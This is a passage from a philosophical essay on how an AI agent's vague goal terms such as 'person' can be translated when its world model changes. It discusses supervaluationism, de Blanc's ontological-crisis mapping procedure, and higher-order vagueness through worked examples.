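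This is a good argument, but it keeps a single meaning for "mass" by reinterpreting "velocity" and "momentum", since Newton's velocity was ordinary velocity. Leitgeb thinks those who want a single referent bear the burden of proof. They would have to show that proper mass is somehow more natural, or that something in the way Newtonians did experiments excluded relativistic mass.

Even if Field was right about "mass", the case may be unusual. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but argues that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, suggests a way to tell when it will. Suppose that coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 52 grams. Dividing gives 10.4, but the only candidates are whole numbers, so we conclude that there are ten coins. Similarly,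 a term can keep its referent through a good deal of error if the candidate referents are far apart, or *sparse*. If they are *dense*, with others arbitrarily close to each one, a slight change in the description can pick out a different referent.

"Person" seems to do worse on this test than "mass". Relativity offers two serious candidates for "mass", while embryology offers a new candidate boundary for "person" at every cell division. An agent that learned that the earth moves would have no such trouble with "the earth", because no other planet comes close to fitting what the agent had believed about the earth.

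### Continuity as a choice

Field explains how old sentences can be true in the light of a new theory, but he leaves open whether a word keeps its meaning when the new theory takes it over. Leitgeb answers with a theory close to supervaluationism that gives up super-truth. His *Ramsey semantics*, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, starts from the same set of admissible interpretations as supervaluationism. It postulates that at least one exists, lets the phrase "an admissible interpretation" pick one out, and defines truth as truth on that interpretation. Nothing determines which one is picked. So Newton's "mass" denotes either relativistic mass or proper mass, and every Newtonian sentence about it is true or false, although in some cases no fact determines which.

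Leitgeb compares a word's meaning in successive theories by comparing its sets of admissible interpretations in each. The table adapts this scheme to the earlier example of "person", where the admissible thresholds were at stages 2, 3 and 4.

| Thresholds admissible afterwards | Kind of change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | specification | The new theory excluded an old option |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | diversification | It added an option and kept the old ones |
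| 1 and 2 | compatible modification | It added and excluded options, and one old option survives |
| 1 | complete revision | No old option survives |

Strictly speaking, a compatible modification is any change in which the two sets overlap, so specification and diversification are special cases of it. A specification keeps every determinate old verdict, but the other changes may not. In the second and third rows, "stage 1 is not a person" was super-true and has become indeterminate.

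Whenever the sets overlap, Leitgeb allows speakers to add a postulate that the word has kept its interpretation. The postulate is a "free semantic posit" that existing facts needn't support, and where none do, the continuity is merely verbal. Scientists can then keep talking as if "mass" had meant the same thing throughout.

This seems harmless in physics but less harmless in a goal. In the third row, the old interpretation puts the threshold at 2, 3 or 4, and the new one puts it at 1 or 2. Postulating that the two are the same forces the threshold to be 2, which makes a stage 2 being a person. An agent that adopted the postulate only to keep its vocabulary tidy would give itself a new duty to protect stage 2 beings. Leitgeb's four kinds of change are still useful, and he notes that supervaluationists can use similar resources without the postulate. For example, an agent could treat a complete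 revision as a reason to ask its designer what to do.

The scheme also has a gap, because Leitgeb, for simplicity, keeps the same domain of objects before and after the change. An ontological crisis changes the domain, so someone has to work out how the contents of the new model relate to those of the old one before the scheme can be applied.

### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc gives a method for doing this with *finite state models*. Such a model has a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step, the agent performs an action, the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading with a probability that depends on the new state. A matrix Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x and a single matrix A of sensor probabilities specify the whole model. Subscripts 0 and 1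 mark the old and new models. Both models use the same actions and sensor readings, because these belong to the agent's body.

The agent has a utility function U for the old states and needs one for the new states. De Blanc's central device is a map φ from new states to old ones, which lets the agent value a new state by finding the old state it corresponds to and looking up that state's value. The map may also give a mixed answer, such as "60% this old state and 40% that one". The new state then gets the average of the old values, weighted by those percentages. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U".

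De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions:

1. It depends only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled the states.
2. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ is an isomorphism, which means that it matches their states one to one and preserves that structure.
3. If they have nearly the same structure, φ is nearly an isomorphism.

To find such a map, de Blanc introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, it needn't be a true inverse. The two maps are good to the extent that they let each model simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what action x would do in a new state. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate the state into the old model with φ, predict the result there, and translate back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the two predictions nearly agree. The same test applies in the other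 direction, and the translated states should also lead to the right sensor readings.

De Blanc measures disagreement with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, D(P‖Q), which is zero when the distribution Q matches P and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation to it. For matrices, D adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps minimises the sum of four quantities:

- D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ), added up over all actions x: how badly the old model predicts the new one's transitions.
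- D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹), added up over all actions x: how badly the new model predicts the old one's.
- D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ): how badly the old model predicts the new one's sensor readings.
- D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹): how badly the new model predicts the old one's.

(The two sensor terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His displayed formula has an extra map in each, which the sizes of the matrices don't allow.)

### The long corridor

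De Blanc tested the method on one small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that cell has value 1 and the others have value 0. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc ran a simple search program ten times, starting from random maps and improving them step by step. It found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, and he kept the best one. This map matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It sends the second new cell to the second old cell and the fourth new cell to the third old cell. The middle cell has no obvious counterpart, and the map splits it almost evenly, with 0.503 to the second old cell and 0.496 to the third. The right end keeps its value of 1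 and everything else gets 0. De Blanc thinks the agent should want this, though he allows that, with some stretching, it might instead want to stand one cell short of the end, where the old corridor would have stopped.

De Blanc also remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the old cells, which return to themselves with a probability of at least 85%, but it overstates the recovery for the new ones. The middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 28%, and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

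The example is also easy because the right end is the only cell in either model that gives the "right end" reading, so the sensors alone almost settle what the goal should become. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second of the four cells, which looks just like the third, the same map would give the second new cell a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5. That may be a sensible compromise, but the number comes from how well each model simulates the other, and it isn't obvious why that should determine how much an agent cares about standing in a particular cell.

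De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and acknowledges that it takes too much computation for large models. It doesn't cover agents whose sensors or motors change, models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous models. Excluding continuous models rules out the paper's opening example, an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics. The states also have no internal structure, so the map shows which old state of the world a new one resembles, but not which things in it are persons. Translating a goal term like "person" would require an efficient way to match larger, structured models, a problem de Blanc leaves to others.

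### Keeping the old model

An agent that keeps its original ontology need never face a crisis, as some people have objected in online forum discussions, but it makes bad predictions. In the corridor, it would expect to get from the left end to the right end in three steps, and it would be wrong every time. De Blanc says that an agent with a fixed ontology "is not a very powerful agent".

A better version of the proposal has the agent use the new model for predictions and keep the old one for values. The new model predicts that stepping right will lead to the middle cell of five. To value that result, the agent has to know which of its four old cells this is, and any rule for deciding this is a translation. De Blanc suggests that a programmer might state the goal in one model and have it translated into a family of others before switching the agent on. The programmer would then have to deal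 with the translation problem in advance, but the agent would always have a goal as long as its later models belonged to the family.

### Must there be one best map?

De Blanc's procedure returns a single pair of maps, but more than one pair can have the best score. For example, a button switches a lamp on and off, and the lamp's state doesn't affect anything the agent senses. The agent wants the lamp on. Its new model describes the same situation as current flowing or not flowing, also switched by a button. De Blanc's first condition rules out using the labels to match "on" with "flowing", and matching "on" with "not flowing" preserves the structure just as perfectly. Both maps have a score of zero, but they rank the two new states in opposite orders.

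Field retells a mathematical example of the same kind from Robert Brandom. An isolated community discovers the square roots of −1 and calls them "/" and "\", where we write "i" and "−i". The two numbers behave in the same way, so no fact could make "i" the correct translation of "/". But anyone who translates "/" as "i" has to translate "\" as "−i".

A similar link can make the lamp case harmless. If the agent was sure that the lamp was off, and it translates its beliefs with the same map as its goal, it will press the button whichever map it uses. But the choice of map can matter if the agent gets its beliefs from somewhere else. If its designer tells it that current is flowing, for example, one map implies that it should press the button and the other that it should leave it alone. The obvious remedy is to drop the first condition and let the agent use what it knows about lamps and currents.

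Ties that don't come from symmetry are harder to remove, and an agent should expect many near-ties when it translates a term whose candidate meanings are closely spaced, such as "person". It could pick the map with the best score, but a tiny advantage in predicting sensor readings is a poor reason to treat one embryo as a person and another as a thing. It could blend the maps, as de Blanc's program did with the middle cell. Or it could treat all the nearly tied maps as admissible and act only on the classifications they share.

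### Three new states

The last of these options extends Field's treatment of old words and de Blanc's maps by combining them, though neither Field nor de Blanc proposes it. Field considers every candidate for a word's reference but doesn't deal with utilities. De Blanc carries utilities across, but he selects one map instead of asking what all the good ones have in common.

Suppose the old model has two states. In A there is a person in the room, and in B there isn't. The agent values A at 1 and B at 0. The new model has three states. In x there is an adult in the room, in y there is an embryo in an incubator, and in z there is only furniture. We assume for now that there are exactly two admissible translations, f and g, although which translations are admissible can also be vague. Both send x to A and z to B, but f sends y to A and g sends y to B.

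| Claim | On f (values 1, 1, 0) | On g (values 1, 0, 0) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is better than z | true | true | super-true |
| x is at least as good as y | true | true | super-true |
| y is at least as good as z | true | true | super-true |
| x is better than y | false | true | indeterminate |
| y is better than z | true | false | indeterminate |
| x is better than y, or y is better than z | true | true | super-true |
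| y is better than x | false | false | super-false |

The agent therefore knows that y is no better than x, no worse than z, and exactly as good as one of them, though it is indeterminate which.

Suppose an action leads to x, y and z with probabilities p, q and r. Its expected value is p + q under f and p under g, so the two translations differ by q, the probability of y. If no available action can bring about y, then q is always zero and the translations assign the same value to everything the agent can do, so their difference over embryos doesn't affect its choices.

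The condition can be relaxed a little. If every action has the same chance of leading to y, say 10%, then f adds 0.1 to the value of each, and their order stays the same. So the disagreement can affect a choice only if some actions are more likely than others to lead to y.

Even then, the agent may not be stuck. If it can bring about either x or y for certain, x is a safe choice because it is at least as good on both translations. Real conflicts involve a trade-off. Suppose one action leads to y for certain, and another leads to x with probability 0.6 and to z otherwise. On f, the values are 1 and 0.6, so the agent should choose y. On g, they are 0 and 0.6, so it should take the gamble. On a blended map that sent y half to A and half to B, y would have a value of 0.5, so the agent should take the gamble, but it should choose y if the probability of x dropped to 0.4. A blend always yields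 an answer, but here the answer depends on the weight of one half, which nothing in the example supports. Without such a weight, the agent needs a separate rule for choosing when its translations conflict.

Translations can also differ harmlessly when every old state they choose between has the same value. In the corridor, for example, the middle cell was mapped partly to the second old cell and partly to the third, and the agent valued neither. An agent in a crisis could use both tests to decide which questions to ask its designer. It can ignore any new state that all its translations give the same value, and any state whose probability its actions don't affect.

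But the answer to the second test can change. An agent that can't build an incubator today may be able to build one next year, and its actions now may determine whether it ever faces the choice. It therefore has to count every state that its plans could eventually make more or less likely, not only the results of its next action.

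## Objections to super-truth since the 1990s

The agent with two translations of "person" knew that an embryo was either exactly as good as an adult or exactly as good as furniture, although nothing settled which. Many philosophers doubt that anyone could know this, because under supervaluationism neither half of the claim is true.

### A boundary at no particular stage

In the running example, "some stage is not a person while the next one is" is super-true. The change can come only after stage 1, 2 or 3, and each of these three instances is true on three precisifications and false on the other six. If truth is super-truth, it is true that there is a last non-person, but it is not true of any particular stage that it is the last.

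Varzi quotes Jamie Tappenden's parody of the complaint, in which the critic stamps a foot and insists that if "either A or B" is true, then EITHER A OR B must be true. Braun and Sider (2007) argue in *Vague, So Untrue* that, on the ordinary conception of truth, an "or" sentence is true only if at least one of the sentences it joins is true, and a "some" sentence only if it has a true instance (provided that everything under discussion has a name). They add that the disputed sentences don't even sound true. If someone says of a borderline patch "it is pink or it is red", people ask which, and nobody can answer.

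The best reply is that the true claim "Definitely, some stage is the last non-person" sounds like the false claim "some stage is definitely the last non-person". Someone who hears the false claim is right to reject it.

Braun and Sider describe a case that favours their opponents. Goldfinger makes James Bond draw a card whose colour decides how Bond will die. If the card is red, Bond will face a bull, and if it is pink, he will be poisoned. But Bond is a skilled bullfighter and has an antidote. The card is on the border between red and pink. Bond is relieved, because the card is pink or red and he will survive either way. Braun and Sider admit that "the card is pink or red" doesn't sound so bad here, though it sounds bad again as soon as someone asks how Goldfinger will decide.

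An agent that destroys a stage 2 being is in Bond's position if its goal forbids both killing persons and destroying things. But suppose its designer lists "no person is killed" and "no thing is destroyed" as separate goals, and tells the agent to report every goal that has definitely failed. For each goal, it is indeterminate whether that goal has failed, so the agent reports nothing, even though it is super-true that one of them has failed. The designer should also have told the agent to assess the two goals together.

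Instructions to stop at a vague boundary are harder for supervaluationism to handle. In another of Braun and Sider's stories, an immortal god has to pile boulders into a giant heap before starting a second task. His friends console him that one day he will add a boulder and have a heap where there was none before. This is good news whichever boulder it is, but if he were ordered to stop at exactly that boulder, there would be none at which stopping would definitely count as obeying. An agent that had to raise a being until it became a person, and no further, would have the same trouble at stages 2, 3 and 4. The lack of a definitely true instance therefore does little harm to an agent that needs only the general claim, but it can leave an agent with an instruction it has no way of clearly following.

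### Two definitions of validity

An argument is *globally valid* if its conclusion is super-true whenever all its premises are. It is *locally valid* if its conclusion is true on every precisification where all its premises are true. For arguments with one conclusion, the two definitions agree as long as the language doesn't contain D ("definitely") or a similar expression. If it does, they can differ. For example, the step from A to DA is globally valid but not locally valid.

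Timothy Williamson pointed out in his 1994 book *Vagueness* that several classical rules of inference then fail under the global definition. In the table, A stands for "stage 2 is a person".

| Rule | Globally valid starting point | What the rule would add | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional proof | From A, infer DA | "If A, then DA" is a logical truth | It is false with the threshold at stage 2 |
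| Contraposition | From A, infer DA | From not-DA, infer not-A | Not-DA is super-true, but not-A is indeterminate |
| Indirect proof | From "A and not-DA", infer a contradiction | "Not both A and not-DA" is a logical truth | It is false with the threshold at stage 2 |
| Reasoning by cases | From A, infer "DA or D(not-A)", and likewise from not-A | From "A or not-A", infer "DA or D(not-A)" | The premise is super-true and the conclusion is super-false |

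These failures could lead an agent into serious errors. Suppose a being at stage 3 suffers a grade 3 injury, and let G be "the goal is met". G is true on five of the nine precisifications, so the goal is neither definitely met nor definitely not met. An agent that contraposes the step from G to DG will conclude that the goal is not met. If it also contraposes the step from not-G to D(not-G), it will conclude that the goal is met, and so believe a contradiction. An agent that reasons by cases will conclude that every outcome is definitely a success or definitely a failure, so it will never see a reason to ask its designer about one.

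Rosanna Keefe, one of the theory's main defenders, proposed weaker rules with an extra D ("definitely"). For example, reasoning by cases would have to start from "definitely A or definitely B" instead of "A or B". As Varzi explains, these rules are safe, but Brian Weatherson noticed that they are too weak to replace the old ones, because they can't prove even "if p, then p". One could keep the old rules for arguments without D and use the new ones elsewhere. Varzi finds this ugly, and adds that the new version of conditional proof implies that whatever is definite is definitely definite, which is unwelcome if "definitely" is itself vague.

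Varzi's own approach is to ask what "valid" should mean. In classical logic it doesn't matter whether we say that a valid argument never leads from truths to something untrue or that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. It does matter once a sentence can be neither true nor false. Varzi counts seven definitions:

- Four are global, and differ in whether they concern super-truth, super-falsity or some mixture of the two.
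- Two are collective, which means that they assess all the premises together as one "and" sentence and all the conclusions together as one "or" sentence.
- One is local.

The usual supervaluationist definition of validity, preservation of super-truth, does worst because it invalidates some classical arguments that have several alternative conclusions, breaks all four rules in the table, and conflicts with higher-order vagueness. Local validity has none of these problems. One of the collective definitions also avoids them, but it guarantees only that premises that aren't super-false won't lead to a super-false conclusion. Varzi wants validity to preserve truth.

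Williamson objected that local validity departs from supervaluationism, since super-truth plays no part in it. Varzi answered that people often reason from premises that aren't super-true. We can suppose that stage 2 is a person and infer that stage 3 is one too, without thinking that the supposition is true. Supervaluationists also lose nothing by choosing local validity, because they can define global validity in terms of it. The argument from A to B is globally valid exactly when the argument from "it is super-true that A" to "it is super-true that B" is locally valid.

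Keefe prefers to keep several definitions of validity for different purposes. A court, for instance, might care more about not deriving falsehoods than about deriving truths. That may suit people, who can usually tell which purpose they have in mind. For an agent, local validity looks safer because it keeps every classical rule and doesn't let the agent infer "the goal is definitely met" from "the goal is met" without a separate premise.

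### Does a precise "person" still mean "person"?

All nine precisifications give "person" an exact boundary, which the English word lacks. In 1996, Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated; and It Can't Be Supervalued*, argued that this disqualifies them. Their argument concerns Al, who has hair on one ninth of his head and is a borderline case of "bald":

1. An admissible precisification must respect conceptual truths. Supervaluationists agree, because this is their reason for excluding precisifications on which something is both red and pink.
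2. It is a conceptual truth that nothing settles whether someone with that much hair is bald. No discovery about the world could show that such people were definitely bald after all.
3. A precisification on which Al is bald violates this truth, and so does one on which he isn't.
4. So "bald" has no admissible precisifications.

The same reasoning would exclude all three thresholds for "person", since each of them settles the status of stages 2 and 3.

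Kit Fine had held that a precisification preserves a word's meaning because it keeps the clear cases unchanged. Fodor and Lepore answer with two calendar reforms. In one, the authorities leave out a single weekday on one occasion, so that a later date that would have been a Monday becomes a Tuesday. This changes which days "Tuesday" applies to, but apparently not what it means. In the other, the authorities abolish Tuesdays, leaving a six-day week. That does seem to change what the words mean, because a week has seven days by definition. Fodor and Lepore conclude that meaning depends on conceptual truths, not on keeping the clear cases. They also deny that stipulation shows what a word could mean. Officials can count ketchup as a vegetable for school lunches, but that doesn't reveal a sense of "vegetable" in which ketchup is one.

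The most promising reply, which Varzi credits to Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin, is that vagueness belongs to the whole set of precisifications, and no single member has to display it. If "definitely" is read as the operator D, "Stage 2 is neither definitely a person nor definitely not a person" is true on all nine precisifications, including the three on which stage 2 is a person. The third step of the argument therefore fails, at least if D expresses the conceptual truth correctly. Possibility works in a similar way, since a coin that landed heads could still have landed tails.

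Fodor and Lepore raise a further question that this reply doesn't answer. If truth on a precisification isn't ordinary truth, why should a sentence be true just because it is true on every precisification? Fine's answer is that the ways of making a word precise are already part of its meaning. This is plausible for "person". People who disagree about where personhood begins still agree that some places to draw the line would be absurd, and someone who didn't see this wouldn't fully understand the word.

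If Fodor and Lepore are right, a designer who rules that stage 3 counts as a person has given the agent a new goal rather than clarified the old one. The agent could instead use the Kleene truth tables to evaluate the sixteen single-injury outcomes, but it could then no longer reach the verdicts that depend on links between borderline claims.

### Jonas and the word "true"

An unsigned note in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, *Notiser* (2026), raises a related puzzle. Jonas is 181 centimetres tall, which makes him a borderline case of "tall". Some precisifications require a height of 182 centimetres and others only 180, so supervaluationists conclude that "Jonas is tall" is neither true nor false. But the precisification at 180 makes the sentence true, and the one at 182 makes it false. Both seem to get its truth value wrong, so it is unclear how either can be admissible.

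Perhaps no precisification of a vague word is admissible. If so, every vague sentence is true on all admissible precisifications, because there are none on which it isn't true, and false on all of them for the same reason. An agent with the goal "no person is harmed" would both meet and fail that goal in every outcome.

A supervaluationist can answer by distinguishing "Jonas is tall" from "'Jonas is tall' is true". The first is true on the precisification at 180. If "true" means super-true, the second is a claim about all the precisifications, and it is false on every one of them. So the precisification at 180 doesn't give the wrong truth value for the sentence. This answer seems to work, but it has the odd result that, on that precisification, Jonas is tall and yet the sentence "Jonas is tall" is not true.

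Williamson had already objected to this result. He regards the schema "'p' is true if and only if p" as central to any respectable notion of truth. Applied to stage 2, it yields two claims:

- "Stage 2 is a person" is true if and only if stage 2 is a person.
- "Stage 2 is not a person" is true if and only if stage 2 is not a person.

Supervaluationists accept that stage 2 either is a person or is not. Suppose also that if stage 2 is a person, then "Stage 2 is a person" is true, and that if it is not, then "Stage 2 is not a person" is true. It follows that one of the two quoted sentences is true, which supervaluationists deny, so they have to give up the schema that yields these conditionals. On their theory, the first conditional is true on the six precisifications with a threshold at stage 3 or 4, and the second is true on the other three. Each conditional is therefore indeterminate, and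 their conjunction is super-false because no precisification makes both true.

Keefe and others usually reply that a sentence and its truth are connected closely enough if each can be inferred from the other. For example, one may infer from "stage 2 is a person" that this sentence is true, and vice versa. But Varzi notes that these inferences are both valid only on the global definition of validity. Adopting that definition means losing the four classical rules, and a supervaluationist who keeps the rules by adopting the local definition can no longer give this reply.

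Varzi adds a second truth operator. On each precisification, it applies to exactly the sentences that are true on that precisification, so it always satisfies the T-schema ("P" is true if and only if P). This solves the technical problem, but if the new operator behaves as people expect "true" to behave, supervaluationists have less reason to insist that truth is super-truth.

### Keeping ordinary truth

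In *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, Roberts recommends that supervaluationists stop identifying truth with super-truth. On this version of the theory, "true" obeys the T-schema, every sentence is true or false, and validity is local. Super-truth is only *definite* truth, which is sufficient for truth but not necessary.

Roberts points out that the supervaluationist solution to the sorites argument doesn't depend on what we say about sentences that are neither super-true nor super-false, because the premise that one more grain never makes a heap is super-false and therefore false. Roberts also objects that the standard theory doesn't apply its own test for truth consistently. If we interpret "true" separately on each precisification, as we do with "bald", then "'Mark is bald' has a truth value" comes out true on all of them. It should therefore be true by the supervaluationist's test, yet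 the standard theory requires us to deny it.

Williamson had foreseen this move too, and thought it left nothing of supervaluationism. He argued that if "definitely" no longer means "truly", we need another way to understand it, and the only candidate he saw was knowledge. On that reading, which is his own epistemic account of vagueness, a borderline case would be one where nobody can know the answer.

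In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams (2011) defends a similar treatment of truth and argues that it differs from the epistemic account over what people should believe. Williams uses the example of a coloured patch hidden in a bag, but the running example also works. Suppose an agent thinks a being is equally likely to be at stage 3 or stage 4. How confident should the agent be that the being is a person?

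If the threshold is at stage 2 or 3, the being is a person either way, so the agent should be certain that it is one. If the threshold is at stage 4, the agent should be 50% confident. On Williams's view, it is indeterminate which of these two levels of confidence the agent should have, but any level in between is definitely wrong. On the epistemic account, an agent that considered the three thresholds equally likely would be about 83% confident, because it would also have to allow for its ignorance of the threshold.

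So the two views differ, and Williamson's charge seems too strong. But the difference doesn't obviously favor the theory. An agent with an unknown threshold at least has a definite degree of confidence to aim for, whereas Williams's agent has two candidates and nothing to settle which is right.

### Vague sentences as untrue

Braun and Sider accept the ordinary notion of truth and conclude that vague sentences never have it. They think a sentence is true only if it expresses exactly one proposition and that proposition is true. A vague word has many equally good candidate meanings, and nothing about how people use it selects one, so a sentence containing it expresses no single proposition. This applies to clear cases as well as borderline ones, so even "a man with no hairs on his head is bald" is untrue. The usual name for this position is *semantic nihilism*.

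Braun and Sider's view is less drastic than it sounds, because speakers normally ignore vagueness, and this does no harm as long as what they say is *approximately true*. A sentence is approximately true if it is true on all the legitimate ways of giving its words a single meaning, which is super-truth under another name. Missing instances are no longer a puzzle about truth, because approximate truth is a different property and needn't behave as truth does. Every instance of Williamson's schema is approximately true.

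The obvious objection to Braun and Sider's theory is that it refutes itself, since its terms "legitimate" and "expresses" are vague too. They agree that the theory is untrue, but reply that it is approximately true, as are nearly all other statements worth making. God could give its vague words exact meanings and so state a version that was exactly true.

That reply is consistent, but Braun and Sider have to complicate their theory to deal with another problem. People ordinarily assume that a sentence expresses one proposition. If every legitimate meaning of "expresses" fits this assumption, then "'snow is white' expresses exactly one proposition" is approximately true, and the central claim of nihilism is approximately false. Braun and Sider respond that the legitimate meanings of "expresses" change when people start attending to vagueness. This may be right, but their main reason for positing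 the change is that their theory requires it.

Iacona, in *Vagueness and Relative Truth*, describes nihilism as "supervaluationism without supertruth" and thinks approximate truth should come in degrees. If John has ten hairs and Ron has a hundred, "John is bald" is closer to the truth than "Ron is bald", even if neither is strictly true. Iacona measures these degrees with the weights he and Iaquinto used for degrees of truth. With equal weights, "the goal is met" is approximately true to degree 5/9 after a grade 3 injury at stage 3.

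Iacona also has to explain how people communicate if no single proposition passes between them. The proposal is that they succeed to the extent that they admit the same precisifications. To measure this for a given sentence, we take the precisifications on which it is true and add both people's weights for each one. We then divide the total for those that both people admit by the total for those that at least one of them admits.

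This natural measure of how well an agent understands its designer compares the boundaries they admit for a term, not their verdicts on cases. Suppose the designer admits thresholds 2 and 3 for "person", the agent admits 3 and 4, and each gives its two thresholds equal weight. "Stage 4 is a person" then scores only 1/2, although both accept it on every precisification they admit. "Stage 3 is a person" scores higher, at 2/3, even though the agent is undecided about it. A designer who wanted to know whether the agent would classify cases correctly would need a different measure.

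### What "the goal is met" would mean

The table shows the status of "the goal is met" on each view of truth, for three of the sixteen outcomes.

| View | Grade 1 injury at stage 3 | Grade 3 injury at stage 3 | Grade 4 injury at stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is super-truth | true | neither true nor false | false |
| Roberts, Williams | definitely true | true or false, but indeterminate which | definitely false |
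| Braun and Sider | untrue, but approximately true | untrue, and neither approximately true nor approximately false | untrue, and approximately false |
| Iacona | approximately true to degree 1 | approximately true to degree 5/9 | approximately true to degree 0 |

On all these views, the same seven outcomes are clear successes, one is a clear failure, and the other eight are in between. The views differ over the word "true", so the choice between them affects an agent only if its instructions use that word or depend on it.

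Suppose the designer writes "report success if it is true that the goal is met". If truth is super-truth, the agent should report success only in the seven clear cases. If Roberts is right, it should report success in those seven, and in the eight unclear cases it is indeterminate whether it should. If Braun and Sider are right and the agent takes the instruction strictly, it should never report success. The designer can avoid the dispute by writing "report success if the goal is met on every admissible precisification". On all these views, the agent should then report success in the same seven cases, provided it is clear which precisifications are admissible.

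## Vagueness about which translations are admissible

An agent can report success on every admissible precisification only if something settles which precisifications are admissible. In the running example, personhood could begin only at stage 2, 3 or 4. If the set of admissible thresholds for a real human developing in an incubator were equally exact, there would be a last millisecond at which the human was definitely not a person, and a later millisecond at which it first became definitely a person. Supervaluationists deny that any particular millisecond definitely marks the start of personhood, but they would then have to defend two exact boundaries that are no easier to believe in than a single exact start.

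In *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, Crispin Wright retells Michael Dummett's example of how hard it is to remove such vagueness. There is no definite line between hills and mountains. Suppose people introduce the word "eminence" for things that are neither definitely hills nor definitely mountains. Some things will then be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences, and adding another word for those would create the same problem again.

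Some borderline regions have sharp edges. Wright also describes a word "pearl" with two rules. Anything with the right composition that an oyster made is a pearl, and nothing without that composition is a pearl. Artificial pearls have the right composition, but no oyster made them, so the rules leave it open whether they are pearls. If someone lines up pearls, artificial pearls and plastic beads, anybody who knows where they came from can point to the first borderline case. Nobody can do this with a row of patches that shade from red into orange. "Person" seems to be like "red" in this respect.

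*Higher-order vagueness* is vagueness about which cases are borderline, and so about which precisifications are admissible. It also makes it vague which translations are admissible, because a translation of "person" into a new model has to respect the clear cases from the old one, and it is vague which cases were clear.

### Admissible from where?

In the standard formal treatment, the set of admissible translations depends on the translation we start from, because each translation makes the whole language precise, including the word "admissible". DA ("definitely A") is true on a translation if A is true on every translation that is admissible from it. D therefore works like "necessarily" in the logic of possible worlds, and its logic depends on the structure of the admissibility relation.

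| Property of the relation | What it means | What follows for D |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Every translation is admissible from itself | T: if DA, then A |
| Symmetric | If u is admissible from t, then t is admissible from u | B: if A, then definitely not definitely not-A |
| Transitive | If u is admissible from t, and v from u, then v is admissible from t | S4: if DA, then DDA |

Almost everyone accepts T, since whatever is definitely true is true. But the three properties together rule out higher-order vagueness, because they divide the translations into separate groups in which every translation is admissible from every other. All the members of a group then agree about what is definite, as they did when there was only one set.

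Most philosophers respond by denying that admissibility is transitive. Two translations that differ by a millisecond may each be admissible from the other, but many such steps can add up to a difference too large for the last translation to be admissible from the first.

Giving up transitivity means giving up S4, which allows "it is clear that Tallulah is tall" and "it is unclear whether it is clear that Tallulah is tall" to both be true. Bobzien, in *If it's clear, then it's clear that it's clear, or is it?*, points out that these claims seem to contradict each other. Bobzien thinks that people have two notions of clarity. *Self-revealing* clarity obeys S4, and even slight doubt at a higher order excludes it. *Concealable* clarity doesn't obey S4, so something can be clear although it is unclear whether it is. An agent's designer might reasonably want self-revealing clarity, because an agent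 that acts only on what is beyond question seems safer.

### A chain of ten translations

Suppose the new model divides human development into eleven phases, numbered 0 to 10. There are ten translations of "person", numbered 1 to 10, and translation n counts phase n and everything later as persons. From each translation, only that translation and its immediate neighbours are admissible. For example, translations 4, 5 and 6 are admissible from translation 5. This admissibility relation is reflexive and symmetric, but not transitive.

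"Phase 6 is a person" is true on translations 1 to 6. It is definitely true on translation 5, because it is true on 4, 5 and 6, the translations admissible from there, but it is not definitely true on translation 6, because translation 7 is admissible from there and makes it false. Each further "definitely" removes another translation from those on which the sentence is true.

| Claim | Translations on which it is true |
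|---|---|
| Phase 6 is a person | 1 to 6 |
| Definitely, phase 6 is a person | 1 to 5 |
| The same with two Ds | 1 to 4 |
| With three | 1 to 3 |
| With four | 1 and 2 |
| With five | 1 |
| With six | none |

An agent instructed to rely only on definite claims may rely on this one according to translations 1 to 5, but not according to the others. The instruction is therefore vague. Requiring the claim to be definitely definite moves the boundary by one translation but leaves the instruction just as vague.

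The designer could instead tell the agent to rely only on claims that are definite at *every* order, meaning they stay true however many Ds we put in front of them. In this chain, those are the claims that are true on all ten translations. They include "phase 10 is a person", "phase 0 is not a person", and links such as "if phase 6 is a person, so is phase 7". But "phase 9 is a person" fails, although it is true on nine of the ten translations. An agent that protected only beings that were definitely persons at every order would protect those at phase 10 but none at earlier phases.

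This is a sharp line between phases 9 and 10, the kind that the relative treatment was supposed to avoid. Its position depends entirely on where the chain stops. If we add an eleventh translation, on which personhood starts even later, then "phase 10 is a person" fails as well. If small enough steps led all the way to translations on which forty-year-olds were not persons, the agent would be left with only links between claims and could no longer count any particular child as a person. The rule that each translation's near neighbours are admissible doesn't determine where the chain ends, so someone has to specify it.

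### The gap principles

The same trouble appears when philosophers try to say in general terms that a word has no sharp boundaries. They can't say that no non-person ever turns into a person from one millisecond to the next, because that is the premise of the sorites argument. But they can say that no case that is *definitely* a person is next to one that is *definitely* not. Delia Graff Fara called such statements *gap principles*, because they require a gap between the two sorts of definite case. This one seems harmless, but if definite persons have no sharp boundary either, a second principle has to hold, that no being is definitely definitely a person while its neighbour is definitely not definitely a person. There is a similar principle for each higher order.

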